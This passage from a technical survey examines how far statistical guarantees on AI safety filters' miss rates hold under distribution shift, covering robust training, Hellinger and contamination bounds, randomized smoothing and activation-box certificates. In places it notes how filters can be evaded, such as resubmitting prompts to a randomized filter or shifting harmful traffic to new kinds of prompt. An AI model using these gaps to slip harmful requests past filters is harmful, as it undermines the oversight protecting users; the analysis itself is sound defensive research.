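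Robust training may choose the same model as ordinary training, as in a one-weight example from Li and colleagues. The weight x lies between 0 and 1, the loss is |1 − xz|, and the data point z is always 1 in training. Ordinary training picks x = 1, which has no loss. If z becomes 1.2 in use, the loss is 0.2, although x = 0.83 would have had almost none. Robust training with a radius of 0.2 allows for any z from 0.8 to 1.2. Its worst-case loss is 1 − 0.8x, which occurs at z = 0.8, so it also picks x = 1. Lowering x to 0.83 would reduce the loss at z = 1.2 but increase it at z = 0.8.

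Li and colleagues find that DRO suits shifts of known size but unknown direction, and that "robust satisficing" can do better when the direction is known but the size is badly underestimated. Robust satisficing allows a slightly higher training loss in order to minimize how fast the loss grows as the data move away from the training distribution. Their experiments concern inventory planning, so they do not show how either method would perform on a safety filter.

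### Why the bounds grow with depth and width

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit noise. Each training example is given a random sign, +1 or −1, and the complexity is how well the best model's losses match the signs, averaged over all the ways of choosing them. With high probability, the true loss exceeds the training loss by at most twice the complexity plus a small allowance for chance. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the class can produce any pattern of losses, the complexity is 1/2. The bound then allows a gap of 1, which is vacuous because the gap can never be larger than that.

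According to *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018), traditional Rademacher complexity bounds are vacuous for deep networks, although bounds that account for the margin tend to match experiments better. Adversarial Rademacher complexity applies the same measure after an attacker has moved each example by up to ε to raise its loss.

For a linear classifier, the attack adds at most ε/√n times the largest dual norm in the class to the complexity. Take 784 features, n = 3,000 examples and an attacker who can change every feature by ε = 0.1. If weight vectors can have any Euclidean length up to 2, the dual norm, which here is the sum of the absolute weights, can reach 56, and the attack adds up to 0.10. If that sum is instead limited to 2, the attack adds less than 0.004. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* proves that bounding the sum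 removes the dependence on the number of features.

The usual proofs for deep networks bound complexity one layer at a time, which doesn't work under attack because an attacker's best move depends on all the layers together. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) instead uses a covering argument, which makes a finite list of networks such that every network in the class behaves almost like one on the list. If the losses of two networks differ by at most u at every input, their losses under attack also differ by at most u, so the same list still works under attack.

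The bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the list's length. Because the list must cover different values of every weight, that logarithm grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. A network with l layers of width h has about lh² weights, so the bound grows roughly as h√l. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* also proves a lower bound, but the two bounds depend differently on depth and width, so some of the growth may come from the proof rather than the networks.

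Chu calculates the size of these factors for GPT-3, a language model with 96 layers of width 12,288. With a billion training examples, the factor for depth and width in the adversarial bound is about 8.1, before multiplying by the norms of the layers and the diameter of the data. Chu proposes a bound without this factor, equal to the attack radius times the largest product of layer norms in the class. But the radius has to be about n^(−1/d) to cover the distance from the sample to the population, which is 0.998 for a billion examples with 12,288 features. The product of norms also remains, and it would be about 8 × 10²⁸ if every layer had a norm of 2.

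Real networks often do better than these bounds imply. In Chu's tests on 1,000 handwritten digits, the gap between training and test accuracy was smaller for images with 3,136 pixels than for images with 196. A bound that simply grew with the number of pixels would imply a larger gap for the larger images.

### Testing the finished model

All these bounds must cover every model in a class, including models that no training run would produce. Covering more models loosens a bound. In the running example, the binomial bound rose from 0.97% for one filter to 1.2% for the best of 20 candidates. A billion weights of 16 bits each have 2^(16 billion) possible settings, and a bound that covers them all must divide the 5% chance of failure among them. Even if the trained filter missed none of its training examples, the developers would need about 1.1 trillion independent harmful examples to prove a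 miss rate below 1%. If they fix the filter before testing it, they need only about 300 fresh harmful prompts with no misses.

A fresh sample also solves the sampling problem for worst-case bounds. The certificate of Sinha and colleagues uses a surrogate loss φ(x), which is a single number for each prompt once the network is trained. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the population average of φ is, with 95% confidence, at most 0.022 above its average on 3,000 fresh prompts, regardless of how many weights the network has.

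Birrell and Shen prove a related result for adversarial training at a fixed radius. They bound the difference between the lowest worst-case loss achievable on the sample and the lowest achievable on the population. With the same sample size, confidence and range of losses, their bound is 0.022 plus a term for the complexity of the class. A fresh test set makes the complexity term unnecessary, but computing φ for a deep network remains hard however much data there is.

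Testing afterward also avoids an assumption about optimization. Birrell and Shen's theorem for the trained model assumes that the model solves the robust training problem, but in practice, training a deep network may not find the worst inputs or the best weights. The binomial bound is valid even when training doesn't find them.

Class-wide bounds can still help developers compare types of model before training. They may also be useful when harmful examples are so scarce that developers cannot set any aside, provided the model class is small enough.

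### Training for the worst group

Group DRO protects against changes in the mix of known groups, so it needs no measure of distance between prompts. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) studied it for deep networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Developers divide the training data into groups, such as types of harm, and the ambiguity set contains every mix of these groups. A mix cannot have a higher average loss than its worst group, so training minimizes the largest group loss.

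The algorithm gives the groups equal weights at first. At each step, it draws examples from one group, calculates their loss and multiplies that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size. It then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1, and adjusts the network to reduce that loss, scaling the adjustment by the group's weight. If two groups have steady losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and η is 0.1, the group with the higher loss has 88% of the weight after 20 updates for each group.

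Minimizing the largest group loss has little effect if the network can fit every training example. Every group then has a training loss close to zero, so the largest group loss and the average loss are both close to their minimum. Robust training therefore doesn't rule out networks that ordinary training would allow, including some that do badly on new examples from a small group. Divergence-based training has the same problem, because reweighting losses of zero still gives zero. Training over a Wasserstein ball avoids it, because the ball also includes distributions with inputs that the network has not fitted.

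Sagawa and colleagues solved the problem with regularization. They either penalized large network weights much more than usual or stopped training early, so the network could no longer fit every training example and the group weights influenced which errors remained. Together with group DRO, this raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy stayed high.

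They also tried adding C/√(group size) to each group's loss, because small groups tend to lose more accuracy between training and testing. In one of their image datasets, the smallest group had 56 examples and the largest had 3,498. With C = 1, this would add 0.13 to the smallest group's loss and 0.017 to the largest group's.

The best-known test on harmful text is CivilComments, part of the 2021 benchmark *WILDS* by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues. It contains about 450,000 online comments labeled for toxicity. The benchmark sorts them into 16 overlapping groups by label and by which of eight demographic identities they mention. With ordinary training, a small language model of the time classified about 92% of test comments correctly, but only about 56% in its worst group. Group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group to about 70% and lowered average accuracy to about 90%.

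A simpler method, giving toxic and harmless comments equal total weight, did almost as well. It raised worst-group accuracy to about 69%, so most of the gain did not require a search for the worst group. Worst-group accuracy can also measure either missed toxic comments or false alarms on harmless ones, depending on which kind of comment the worst group contains.

Results on entirely new kinds of data have been weaker. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested group DRO and other methods on types of images left out of training. Carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as the specialized methods. Similarly, in Fomin's experiments on safety filters, giving some training examples more weight did not close the gap on held-out datasets.

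Evidence from reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training, is more encouraging. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic (2025) trained reward models robustly on one collection of human preferences and tested them on two other datasets. Accuracy improved on average, most clearly on tasks such as reasoning. They also proved that their training algorithms converge, but convergence does not bound the reward model's error rate on a new distribution.

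Developers can prove a bound on the miss rate of a filter trained with group DRO by testing the finished filter on each group. The filter in the running example missed 12 of 300 weapons prompts and 8 of 2,700 others. If we split the 5% chance of failure equally between the groups, the exact upper bounds on their miss rates are about 6.9% and 0.6%. With 95% confidence, the overall miss rate is below 6.9% for every mix of the two groups.

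Suppose group DRO produces another filter that misses 6 of 300 fresh weapons prompts and 20 of 2,700 others. It misses 26 prompts in total, compared with 20 for the previous filter, but the bound on the miss rate for every mix of the two groups falls to about 4.3%. This bound fails if the prompts within a group change, for example because people asking about weapons start writing in another language.

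## Can a bound hold without looking inside the network?

Anyone who knows a filter's miss rate before a shift and the size of the shift can bound the miss rate afterward without knowing anything about the network. Weber and colleagues prove such a bound for shifts measured in Hellinger distance. It covers new prompts within a familiar group as well as changes in the mix of groups. But the bound rises quickly as the shift grows, and the size of the shift is very hard to measure.

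### Distributions as unit vectors

A distribution over prompts can be represented as a vector with one entry for each possible prompt, equal to the square root of that prompt's probability. The squared entries add up to 1, so the vector has a length of 1. For two distributions p and q, the cosine of the angle between their vectors is Σ√(p·q), which equals 1 − H², where H is the Hellinger distance. The angle ranges from 0° for identical distributions to 90° for distributions with no prompt in common. A Hellinger distance of 0.1 corresponds to 8.1°, and a distance of 0.3 to 24.5°.

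Weber and colleagues compare three vectors. The first represents the old distribution and the second represents the new one. The third is the first with each entry multiplied by the model's success on that input, which for a filter is 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss. Their inner products form a table called a Gram matrix. The test results and the size of the shift determine every entry except the inner product of the second and third vectors.

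The determinant of a Gram matrix is the squared volume of the box that the vectors span, so it cannot be negative. This confines the unknown entry to a range. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits an inner product to the product of the vectors' lengths, then turns the bottom of that range into a lower bound on the share of prompts caught after the shift. For a miss rate p and a radius ρ, the result is

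worst-case miss rate ≤ p + 2√( s(1 − s) · p(1 − p) ) + s(1 − 2p), with s = ρ²(2 − ρ²).

The right-hand side equals sin²(α + θ), where α is the angle whose squared sine is p, and θ is the angle between the two distributions. A miss rate of 1% gives α = 5.7°. A Hellinger distance of 0.1 adds 8.1°, for a total of 13.8°, so the bound is sin²(13.8°) = 5.7%. The bound becomes vacuous when the total reaches 90°, which for a 1% miss rate happens at a Hellinger distance of about 0.95.

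| Hellinger distance | Bound if the old miss rate is 1% | Bound if the old miss rate is 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 44% |

For miss rates, nobody can tighten this bound without more information about the filter or the shift. An adversary can reach 5.7% at a distance of 0.1 by making every missed prompt 5.7 times as common and every caught prompt slightly rarer. Even a perfect filter gets a bound of 2.0%, because a distance of 0.1 allows 2% of the traffic to be prompts that never occurred before.

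The bound also has a version for any loss between 0 and some maximum. This version uses the mean and variance of the loss. If two models have the same mean loss, the one with the lower variance gets the lower bound.

### From 3,000 prompts to a bound

The formula uses the true miss rate, but developers have only a sample. Weber and colleagues therefore center the Hellinger ball on the population and use the sample to bound the population's mean loss and standard deviation. Centering the ball on the sample would not work, because any continuous distribution is at the maximum Hellinger distance of 1 from a finite set of points.

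For the filter that missed 20 of 3,000 harmful prompts, their inequalities limit the mean to 3.1% and the standard deviation to 0.131, with 95% confidence. At a distance of 0.1, these values bound the miss rate at 8.7%. The exact binomial calculation gives a tighter bound of 5.7%. The standard deviation of a miss rate p is always √(p(1 − p)), so the formula needs only a limit on p, which is 0.97%. More test prompts would help little, since the bound would still be 4.9% if the true miss rate were known to be 0.67%.

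### Tests on images and text

The calculation needs only the losses on a test set, so it works for very large models. Weber and colleagues applied it to the image classifier EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet's photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, and to two language models, BERT on Yelp reviews and DeBERTa on SNLI's sentence pairs. They describe their results as the first non-vacuous bounds under distribution shift for problems as large as ImageNet. However, a bound is non-vacuous if it is below 100%, and the formula gives such a bound for any accurate classifier if the assumed distance is small enough, so these results do not show that the bounds would be useful for the shifts that occur in practice.

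To test the bounds, the researchers generated 100,000 random mixes of classes from CIFAR-10 and Yelp, removing some classes and adding unseen ones. The bounds held, with a clear gap between them and the actual losses. This gap is expected because a random mix is unlikely to be the worst one.

The bounds were much closer to the measured error in an experiment with colored digits. In the training images, digits from 0 to 4 were green and digits from 5 to 9 were red, and the test images had the colors reversed. The network learned to rely on color, so it classified the training images perfectly and failed on the test images. Further tests used mixtures of the two sets in different proportions. If a share γ of the mixture has the original colors, its Hellinger distance from the training distribution is √(1 − √γ), and the bound for a classifier that makes no errors on the training distribution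 is 1 − γ. A network that misclassifies every recolored digit has exactly that error rate, so the bound was close because almost every recolored digit caused an error.

Weber and colleagues also compared their Hellinger bound with two Wasserstein certificates, including one from Sinha and colleagues, on synthetic data with two features. Each class was a round cloud of points, and the shift moved every point by the same amount. Sinha and colleagues' certificate quickly became vacuous as the shift grew. Both Wasserstein certificates loosened as the networks grew wider or deeper, while the Hellinger bound barely changed.

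The width of the clouds favored the Hellinger bound. The clouds had a standard deviation of 1, so moving every point by 0.5 gave a Hellinger distance of only 0.18. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same move would have given a distance of 0.98, and the bound for a classifier with a 1% error rate would have been vacuous. The Wasserstein distance is 0.5 in both cases.

*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to text generation. It bounds the risk that a language model's answers differ too much from reference answers, for models that can first retrieve relevant documents. On four text datasets, the bounds stayed above the measured risk, sometimes by only about 0.001, including when the test distribution had shifted. But the guarantee under shift again requires a limit on how far the distribution moves.

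### When part of the traffic is new

A much simpler bound applies if an operator can limit the share of harmful traffic that is wholly new. Suppose that a share a is new and the rest follows the old distribution. In the worst case the filter misses every new prompt, so

miss rate ≤ (1 − a) × old miss rate + a.

With an old miss rate of 1% and a = 5%, the bound is 0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95%. Statisticians call this model Huber contamination. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version, in which the worst-case loss is (1 − a) times the average loss plus a times the largest possible loss.

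The Hellinger distance for the same shift is about 0.16, which gives a bound of 10.2%. This bound is higher because the Hellinger ball also includes distributions in which the prompts the filter already missed become more common. For a change in the mix of familiar prompts, however, the Hellinger bound can be the lowest. The table compares three bounds for a filter with a miss rate of 1% before the shift.

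| Change in harmful traffic | Contamination bound | Total variation bound | Hellinger bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of prompts are wholly new | 5.95% | 6% | 10.2% |
| 10% of prompts are wholly new | 10.9% | 11% | 16.8% |
| Familiar slang grows from 10% to 20% of prompts | 12% | 11% | 5.7% |

If the share of prompts containing slang grows from 10% to 20%, a ninth of the new traffic counts as arbitrary under the contamination model, even though the test set already contained such prompts. An operator who knew all three measures could use whichever bound was lowest.

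None of these bounds distinguishes shifts that increase errors from shifts that don't. If the harmful share of all traffic rises from 1% to 10%, the Hellinger distance is again about 0.16, but the miss rate stays the same. A filter whose miss rate and false-alarm rate are both 1% would still err on 1% of all inputs, while the Hellinger bound on its overall error rate would be 10%. Weber and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which arises because a certificate for one type of shift also covers every other shift of the same size.

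Applying the bound to harmful prompts alone solves the problem in this case, because their distribution has not changed and the distance is therefore zero. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) uses a related idea, dividing a population into subpopulations to compute Hellinger certificates for fairness.

Training can also account for contamination. Under the logistic loss, a single new input can have an arbitrarily large loss, so the worst-case loss is infinite for any positive a. Chen and colleagues avoid this by limiting the new inputs to a region that contains most of the training data. They tested this method on the CivilComments toxicity task, using a linear classifier that read fixed features of the text. Adding contamination to group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group from 45.6% to 51.6%, and average accuracy from 77.0% to 82.8%. Ordinary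 training had a higher average accuracy of 89.1%, but its accuracy in the worst group was only 2.2%. We cannot tell from these results whether a deep network would benefit in the same way.

### Adding noise before classifying

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) uses Wasserstein distance, because total variation and similar distances reach their maximum whenever two distributions share no inputs. Earlier Wasserstein bounds were loose because they depended on the network's Lipschitz constant. The paper avoids needing that constant by changing the network's input.

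The method is a form of randomized smoothing. The system classifies a random variant of each input x, such as x plus Gaussian noise, instead of x itself. Two nearby inputs produce many of the same variants with similar probabilities, so their chances of a correct verdict differ by at most the total variation distance between their distributions of variants. This bound holds for any network, however sharply its output changes with its input, because it depends only on the noise and the two inputs.

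Let ψ(r) be an upper limit on that total variation distance for inputs that are r apart, and suppose that ψ is increasing and concave, so that it never bends upward. If a shift moves inputs by an average distance of at most ε, each input's chance of a correct verdict changes by at most ψ of the distance it moved. The average of a concave function is never more than the function's value at the average, so

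|accuracy before the shift − accuracy after it| ≤ ψ(ε).

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, ψ(ε) is erf(ε/(2√2·σ)), where erf is the error function. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, this is 0.197, so accuracy falls by at most 19.7 percentage points. A filter that misses 1% of noisy harmful inputs before the shift would miss at most 20.7% after it. At ε = 0.05, the miss rate rises by at most 2.0 points. For small shifts, the bound rises by about 0.4/σ per unit of distance, compared with a Lipschitz product of 4,096 for the twelve-layer network in an earlier section.

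The drawback is that the filter has to work on noisy inputs. With 400 features and σ = 1, the noise typically moves an input by about √400 = 20 units, 40 times the shift of 0.5 in the example. A larger σ makes the bound rise more slowly, but it usually also raises the miss rate the bound starts from.

Testing takes little compute because each test input needs only one random variant, and the binomial bound then applies to the results. Kumar and colleagues computed certificates with 99.9% confidence from 100,000 samples in about 25 seconds. Certifying the verdict on a single input by smoothing takes roughly as many samples as certifying accuracy over the whole distribution.

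Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs. For natural shifts, they randomized only a few image settings, such as the strength of red, green and blue, so they could certify color changes that alter almost every pixel. When the smoothing picked one color channel at random, certified accuracy was 87.1% for color shifts of any size. For hue changes, they rotated the hue at random, which gave the same distribution of variants whatever the original hue, so the bound did not depend on the size of the shift either.

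These certificates apply only if the shift consists of the chosen kind of change. Kumar and colleagues define the distance between two images as infinite if no color change turns one into the other, so even a small share of unrelated images makes the Wasserstein distance infinite. An operator could treat that share as contamination and assume that the filter misses all of it. If 5% of inputs are unrelated and the miss rate on the rest is at most 4% after allowing for the shift, the overall miss rate is at most 0.95 × 4% + 5% = 8.8%.

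They also used pixel noise against an attacker whose changes were limited in average size. The attacker concentrated its changes on the photographs that were easiest to misclassify. The smoothed network's certified accuracy was well above the accuracy of an undefended network under this attack.

Randomness creates a separate problem for a safety filter. If the filter draws new noise for each submission, a user who resubmits the same prompt has another chance to get it through. The theorem bounds the average miss rate per submission, not the chance that a user eventually succeeds after repeated attempts.

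Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, earlier used noise to make the search for the worst input easier. They proved that Gaussian noise makes the average loss of any network smooth, including one with ReLU units. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the curvature of this average is at most 2/σ². With σ = 1 the limit is 2, against about 17 million from the layer-by-layer calculation for the twelve-layer network. However, Yang and colleagues measure the shift after adding the noise, so the noise uses up part of the radius. Their experiments, like those of Kumar and colleagues, used only images.

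### What smoothing text would require

The theorem would also apply to prompts if developers could randomize them with a provable limit ψ. For example, a system could hide each word with 70% probability and classify what remains. Two prompts of the same length that differ in one word then produce the same variants whenever that word is hidden, so ψ(1) = 30%. If they differ in two words, both must be hidden, so ψ(2) = 1 − 0.7² = 51%. If a shift replaces an average of 0.1 words per prompt, the miss rate rises by at most 3 percentage points. Counting the changed prompts instead would give a limit of 10 points.

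But the filter would have to recognize harm from about 30% of the words. In a twelve-word prompt, all twelve words would be hidden 1.4% of the time. If the filter passed these blank prompts, its miss rate would be at least 1.4%, and if it flagged them, its false-alarm rate would be at least 1.4%.

A bound based on randomly hiding words also does not cover inserted words or paraphrases that replace nearly every word. Covering insertions requires other random edits. Covering paraphrases would require a distance based on meaning and a way to randomize prompts so that those with similar meanings provably produce overlapping variants. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that for images, too, distances fixed in advance may not suit more complicated visual changes.

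### Measuring the shift

All these bounds require knowing the radius or the share of new traffic. Under covariate shift, the Hellinger distance depends only on the inputs, so operators could in principle estimate it from unlabeled traffic. But Weber and colleagues describe estimating such distances from data as "largely an open problem" and treat it as separate from the certificate.

A theorem in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (Hore and Barber, 2026) rules out a general way to bound total variation distance from samples. It covers any method that uses two samples to compute an upper limit on the distance and is valid for every pair of distributions. If both distributions are continuous, such a method with 95% confidence must return 1, the largest possible distance, at least 95% of the time. This holds for samples of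 any size, even if the two distributions are identical. Two samples from continuous distributions almost never share a point, so they could have come from distributions that do not overlap at all. The same result follows for Hellinger distance, because a Hellinger distance below 1 also limits total variation to less than 1.

Prompts are discrete, so the same prompt can occur twice, but there are too many possible prompts for this to help. Hore and Barber cite results showing that, for distributions over K possible outcomes, even testing whether two distributions are identical or clearly different can take a sample that grows as K^(2/3). With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 2 × 10⁵⁶ sequences of twelve words, so K^(2/3) would exceed 10³⁷.

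Proving that a shift is large is much easier than proving that it is small. If 4% of the new prompts are in French and none of the old ones were, the total variation distance is at least 0.04. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) derives lower bounds from a classifier trained to tell the two samples apart. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) uses the same principle to estimate the distance as 1 minus twice the classifier's error rate. If the best possible classifier is wrong 45% of the time, the distance is 0.10. But a classifier that misses a real difference makes the shift look smaller than it is, so its estimate can't serve as the upper bound that a certificate needs.

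A change in a filter's miss rate also gives a lower limit on the size of the distribution shift. Google's linear probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones, which implies a Hellinger distance of at least 0.73 between the two distributions, ignoring sampling error. At that distance, the upper bound on the miss rate of the probe that Google selected for further study is 97%, while its measured miss rate is 3%.

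Upper limits on the distance between distributions are possible without assumptions if we use a coarser measure. Hore and Barber add the same random noise to both samples and bound the total variation distance between the noisy distributions, which they call the blurred distance. A filter that uses randomized smoothing adds the same noise before classifying, so its inputs follow the noisy distribution and its miss rate can change by no more than the blurred distance. The method loses power when inputs have many features relative to the sample size, unless the data lie close to a low-dimensional space. An operator with enough harmful prompts to estimate the distance could again test the filter directly, but one estimate would cover every filter that uses the same noise.

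Another approach is to sort prompts into a fixed set of categories and compare how often each one occurs. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) does this for the tasks that AI agents face in evaluation and in deployment. With ten categories and 3,000 prompts from each source, a standard inequality puts the estimated total variation distance within about 0.084 of the true value, with 95% confidence. The bound on the miss rate would therefore rise by 8.4 percentage points even if the two samples had identical proportions. Like the group bounds in the previous section, the estimate does not cover changes within a category.

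Measuring distribution shift across all traffic would hide changes in the harmful prompts, which matter most. If 0.1% of prompts are harmful, attackers could replace every one of them with a new kind of prompt, and the total variation distance across all traffic would be only 0.001. The distance for harmful prompts alone would be 1, so the bound on the miss rate would be vacuous.

Without data from deployment, the radius is an assumption. Chen and colleagues point out that no one can tell from training data alone how contaminated later data will be. They therefore treat the contamination level as a "robustness budget" and choose it by testing on held-out data, as developers often choose a Wasserstein radius.

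## What do linear guarantees say about a linear classifier built on a deep network's activations?

Linear guarantees hold exactly for changes in the activations, but they do not limit how far a change in the text can move those activations. Many safety filters use a deep network to turn a prompt x into a vector of activations h(x), then a single linear layer to compute the score w·h(x) + b. Linear probes have this form, as do language models fine-tuned with a classification layer at the end.

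### From text to activations

If we treat h(x) as the input, the filter is an ordinary linear classifier. The distance from a prompt's activations to the boundary is again the margin divided by ‖w‖, so there is no need to multiply the norms of the network's layers. Suppose all but 20 of 3,000 harmful test prompts have activations at least 0.5 inside the boundary. Then the earlier bound of about 11% on the miss rate holds for every distribution of activations within 0.05 of the population's, regardless of the network's depth.

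But an operator needs a guarantee about changes in the text. Suppose that replacing one word moves the activations by at most 4 units. A shift that replaces an average of 0.1 words per prompt could then move them by up to 0.4 units on average, and the same formula gives a bound of 0.4 × 2 + 0.97%, or about 81%. Even this bound requires someone to prove the 4-unit limit, which means finding out how sharply the deep network's activations can change when the text changes.

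Total variation and Hellinger distance avoid this difficulty. Passing two distributions through the same network cannot increase either distance, so a limit on the text shift also limits the activation shift. However, bounds based on these distances already apply to the whole filter, so using a linear layer does not improve them.

Distance in activation space can also be misleading, because only movement along w changes the score. An edit that moves the activations 5 units at right angles to w doesn't change the classification, while one that moves them 0.5 units straight toward the boundary may cause a miss.

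### The worst corner of a box

Instead of limiting how far activations move, one can try to describe all the activations that harmful prompts produce and check that the linear layer flags every one. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues do this with boxes. They run known harmful prompts through the network and record the lowest value lᵢ and the highest value uᵢ of each feature. The lowest score in the resulting box is

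z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

A linear classifier's lowest score in a box of feature values is at the corner where each feature with a positive weight has its lowest value and each feature with a negative weight has its highest. The sigmoid preserves the order of scores, so if the output at this corner is above the threshold, the output is above it everywhere in the box. The calculation is exact and takes one pass through the features.

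For example, suppose there are two features, the weights are 1 and −1, b is zero, and three harmful prompts have activations (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2). Each prompt scores 1, or 0.73 after the sigmoid, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 catches all three. The box runs from 1 to 3 on the first feature and from 0 to 2 on the second. Its worst corner is (1, 2), which scores −1, or 0.27 after the sigmoid. The box therefore fails the check, even though the filter caught every prompt and none of the prompts is at that corner.

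Kezins and colleagues reduce this problem by rotating each box to align with the directions in which the activations vary most, a technique from earlier work on verifying text classifiers. In the example, the three points lie on a diagonal line. A box along this line has no width, and every point in it scores 1, so the box passes.

Rotation helps much less when there are many features. Suppose that 768 features are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, and that the filter weights them equally. Among 10,000 prompts, the lowest value of each feature will be almost 4 standard deviations below its average. The worst corner combines these 768 lowest values, so its score is about 107 standard deviations below the average score. Even an excellent filter would fail this check, because the corner is far more extreme than any real prompt.

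### Three filters that failed

The team trained three filters on the AEGIS 2.0 dataset, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They built the boxes from 10,000 harmful exchanges in ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hateful statements. For each filter, they tried one box around all the activations and separate boxes around clusters of them. In every configuration, the boxes contained activations that the filter would let through.

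Kezins and colleagues conclude that none of the filters offers a strict guarantee over the region of harmful activations. But the single boxes had to fail, because each contained an exchange that its filter missed. Of the 10,000 exchanges, BERT scored one at 0.070, GPT-2 scored one at 0.002 and Llama scored one at 0.003, all far below the filters' thresholds. Scoring the exchanges would have shown that the single boxes fail, without any geometry. The failures of the clustered boxes are harder to interpret because the clustering method discards outliers, so those boxes may not contain the missed exchanges, and the corners where they fail may be empty.

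Passing would not always have been a good result either. The team tested how well the boxes separate harmful from harmless activations, using 100 held-out exchanges of each kind. GPT-2's single box contained 83 of the harmful exchanges and, judging by its precision of 56%, about 65 of the harmless ones. To pass, the filter would have had to flag everything in the box, including those 65. Llama's single box contained only 23% of the held-out harmful exchanges, so a pass would have left the other 77% without a certificate.

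### The mixture certificate

The team also described the harmful activations with a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of normal distributions. A linear layer turns each of these into a normal distribution of scores. If component c has weight π_c, and its scores have mean μ_c and standard deviation s_c, the share of harmful activations above the threshold is

Σ π_c · Φ( (μ_c − t) / s_c ),

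where t is the threshold before the sigmoid and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For instance, if half the activations have scores with a mean of 2, half have scores with a mean of 1, both standard deviations are 1 and t is 0, the filter catches 97.7% of one half and 84.1% of the other, or about 91% overall.

The table compares these certificates with results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless exchanges. The team used two thresholds, one that balances the two kinds of error and the zero-miss threshold described earlier. For Llama, the two thresholds are the same.

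| Filter | AUC | Threshold | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Mixture certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.823 | 0.37 | 85% | 25% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.823 | 0.15 | 100% | 83% | 98% |
| BERT | 0.956 | 0.48 | 86% | 6% | 55% |
| BERT | 0.956 | 0.13 | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| Llama | 0.994 | 0.80 | 100% | 3% | 80% |

GPT-2 has the highest certificate at the balanced thresholds, although it is the worst at separating harmful from harmless exchanges. This is possible because the certificate does not measure false alarms. A filter that flagged everything would have a certificate of 100%, and the two highest certificates in the table are for filters that flagged most of the harmless exchanges.

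The certified rates also differ from the shares of harmful exchanges that the filters caught in the test. GPT-2 caught 85%, less than its certified 90%, though chance could explain the gap. Llama's certificate implies that it catches 80%, while the test implies a rate above about 97%. BERT caught 86%, while its certificate implies 55%. Either the fitted mixtures describe Llama's and BERT's scores badly, or the 100 test exchanges were easier than the 10,000 behind the certificates. BERT's 100% at the lower threshold can't be literally true, because the exchange it scored at 0.070 is below the threshold of 0.13.

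Some of the error probably comes from how the team fitted Llama's mixture. Llama has so many features that estimating how they vary together would have taken far more data, so the team treated them as uncorrelated within each component. Suppose two features have weights of 1, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of −0.8, and the average score is 1.2 above the threshold. Their variations largely cancel out, so the filter catches about 97% of harmful prompts, but a model that ignores the correlation gives 80%. With a positive correlation, the same simplification would make the certificate too high.

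The mixture certificate is therefore an estimate, not a proven lower bound. Counting the misses among the 10,000 exchanges would have given a bound without assuming any shape for the distribution. For example, if a filter missed 100 of them, the exact binomial upper bound on its miss rate would be about 1.2%, provided the exchanges were independent draws.

### Which activations can a prompt produce?

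Both kinds of certificate cover only the linear layer. They apply to a new harmful prompt if its activations fall in the region that the developers described, but the deep network determines where those activations fall. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that types of harm absent from their 10,000 exchanges, such as help with weapons, get no certificate.

Linear guarantees also cannot turn a failing corner back into text, and there may be no text that produces it. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that when someone adds a vector directly to a model's activations, no prompt produces exactly the resulting activations, with probability 1 over the model's random starting weights. This is because there are only countably many prompts, while activation space is continuous, so almost every point in it is not produced by any prompt.

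A failing box may still correspond to a real weakness. An attacker does not need to reach the exact corner, because any activations on the wrong side of the boundary will do, and there are so many possible prompts that some may produce such activations. A passing box is good evidence about real prompts whose activations fall inside it.

Smaller boxes are easier to certify but contain fewer real prompts. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade-off on a small network that reads 30-number summaries of sentences. One task was to recognize people asking whether they were talking to a robot, and the other was to recognize medical questions. The table shows how many boxes were certified and how many reworded versions of the training sentences fell inside any box.

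| Boxes | Robot questions: passed | Robot questions: rewordings inside | Medical questions: passed | Medical questions: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny cube around each sentence | 89% | 1.95% | 98% | 0.09% |
| One large box | 0% | 51% | 0% | 37% |
| Box around each sentence and its rewordings | 12% | 48% | 62% | 29% |

The tiny cubes have high pass rates but cover almost nothing that a user would type. Boxes built from rewordings covered much more, and training the network against the worst points inside them made more of them pass. But the last row counts rewordings inside any box, including boxes that failed, so the share with a certificate is smaller. The test rewordings also came from the same kinds of edits to the same sentences as the rewordings used to build the boxes, which makes them easier to anticipate than a new author's prompts.

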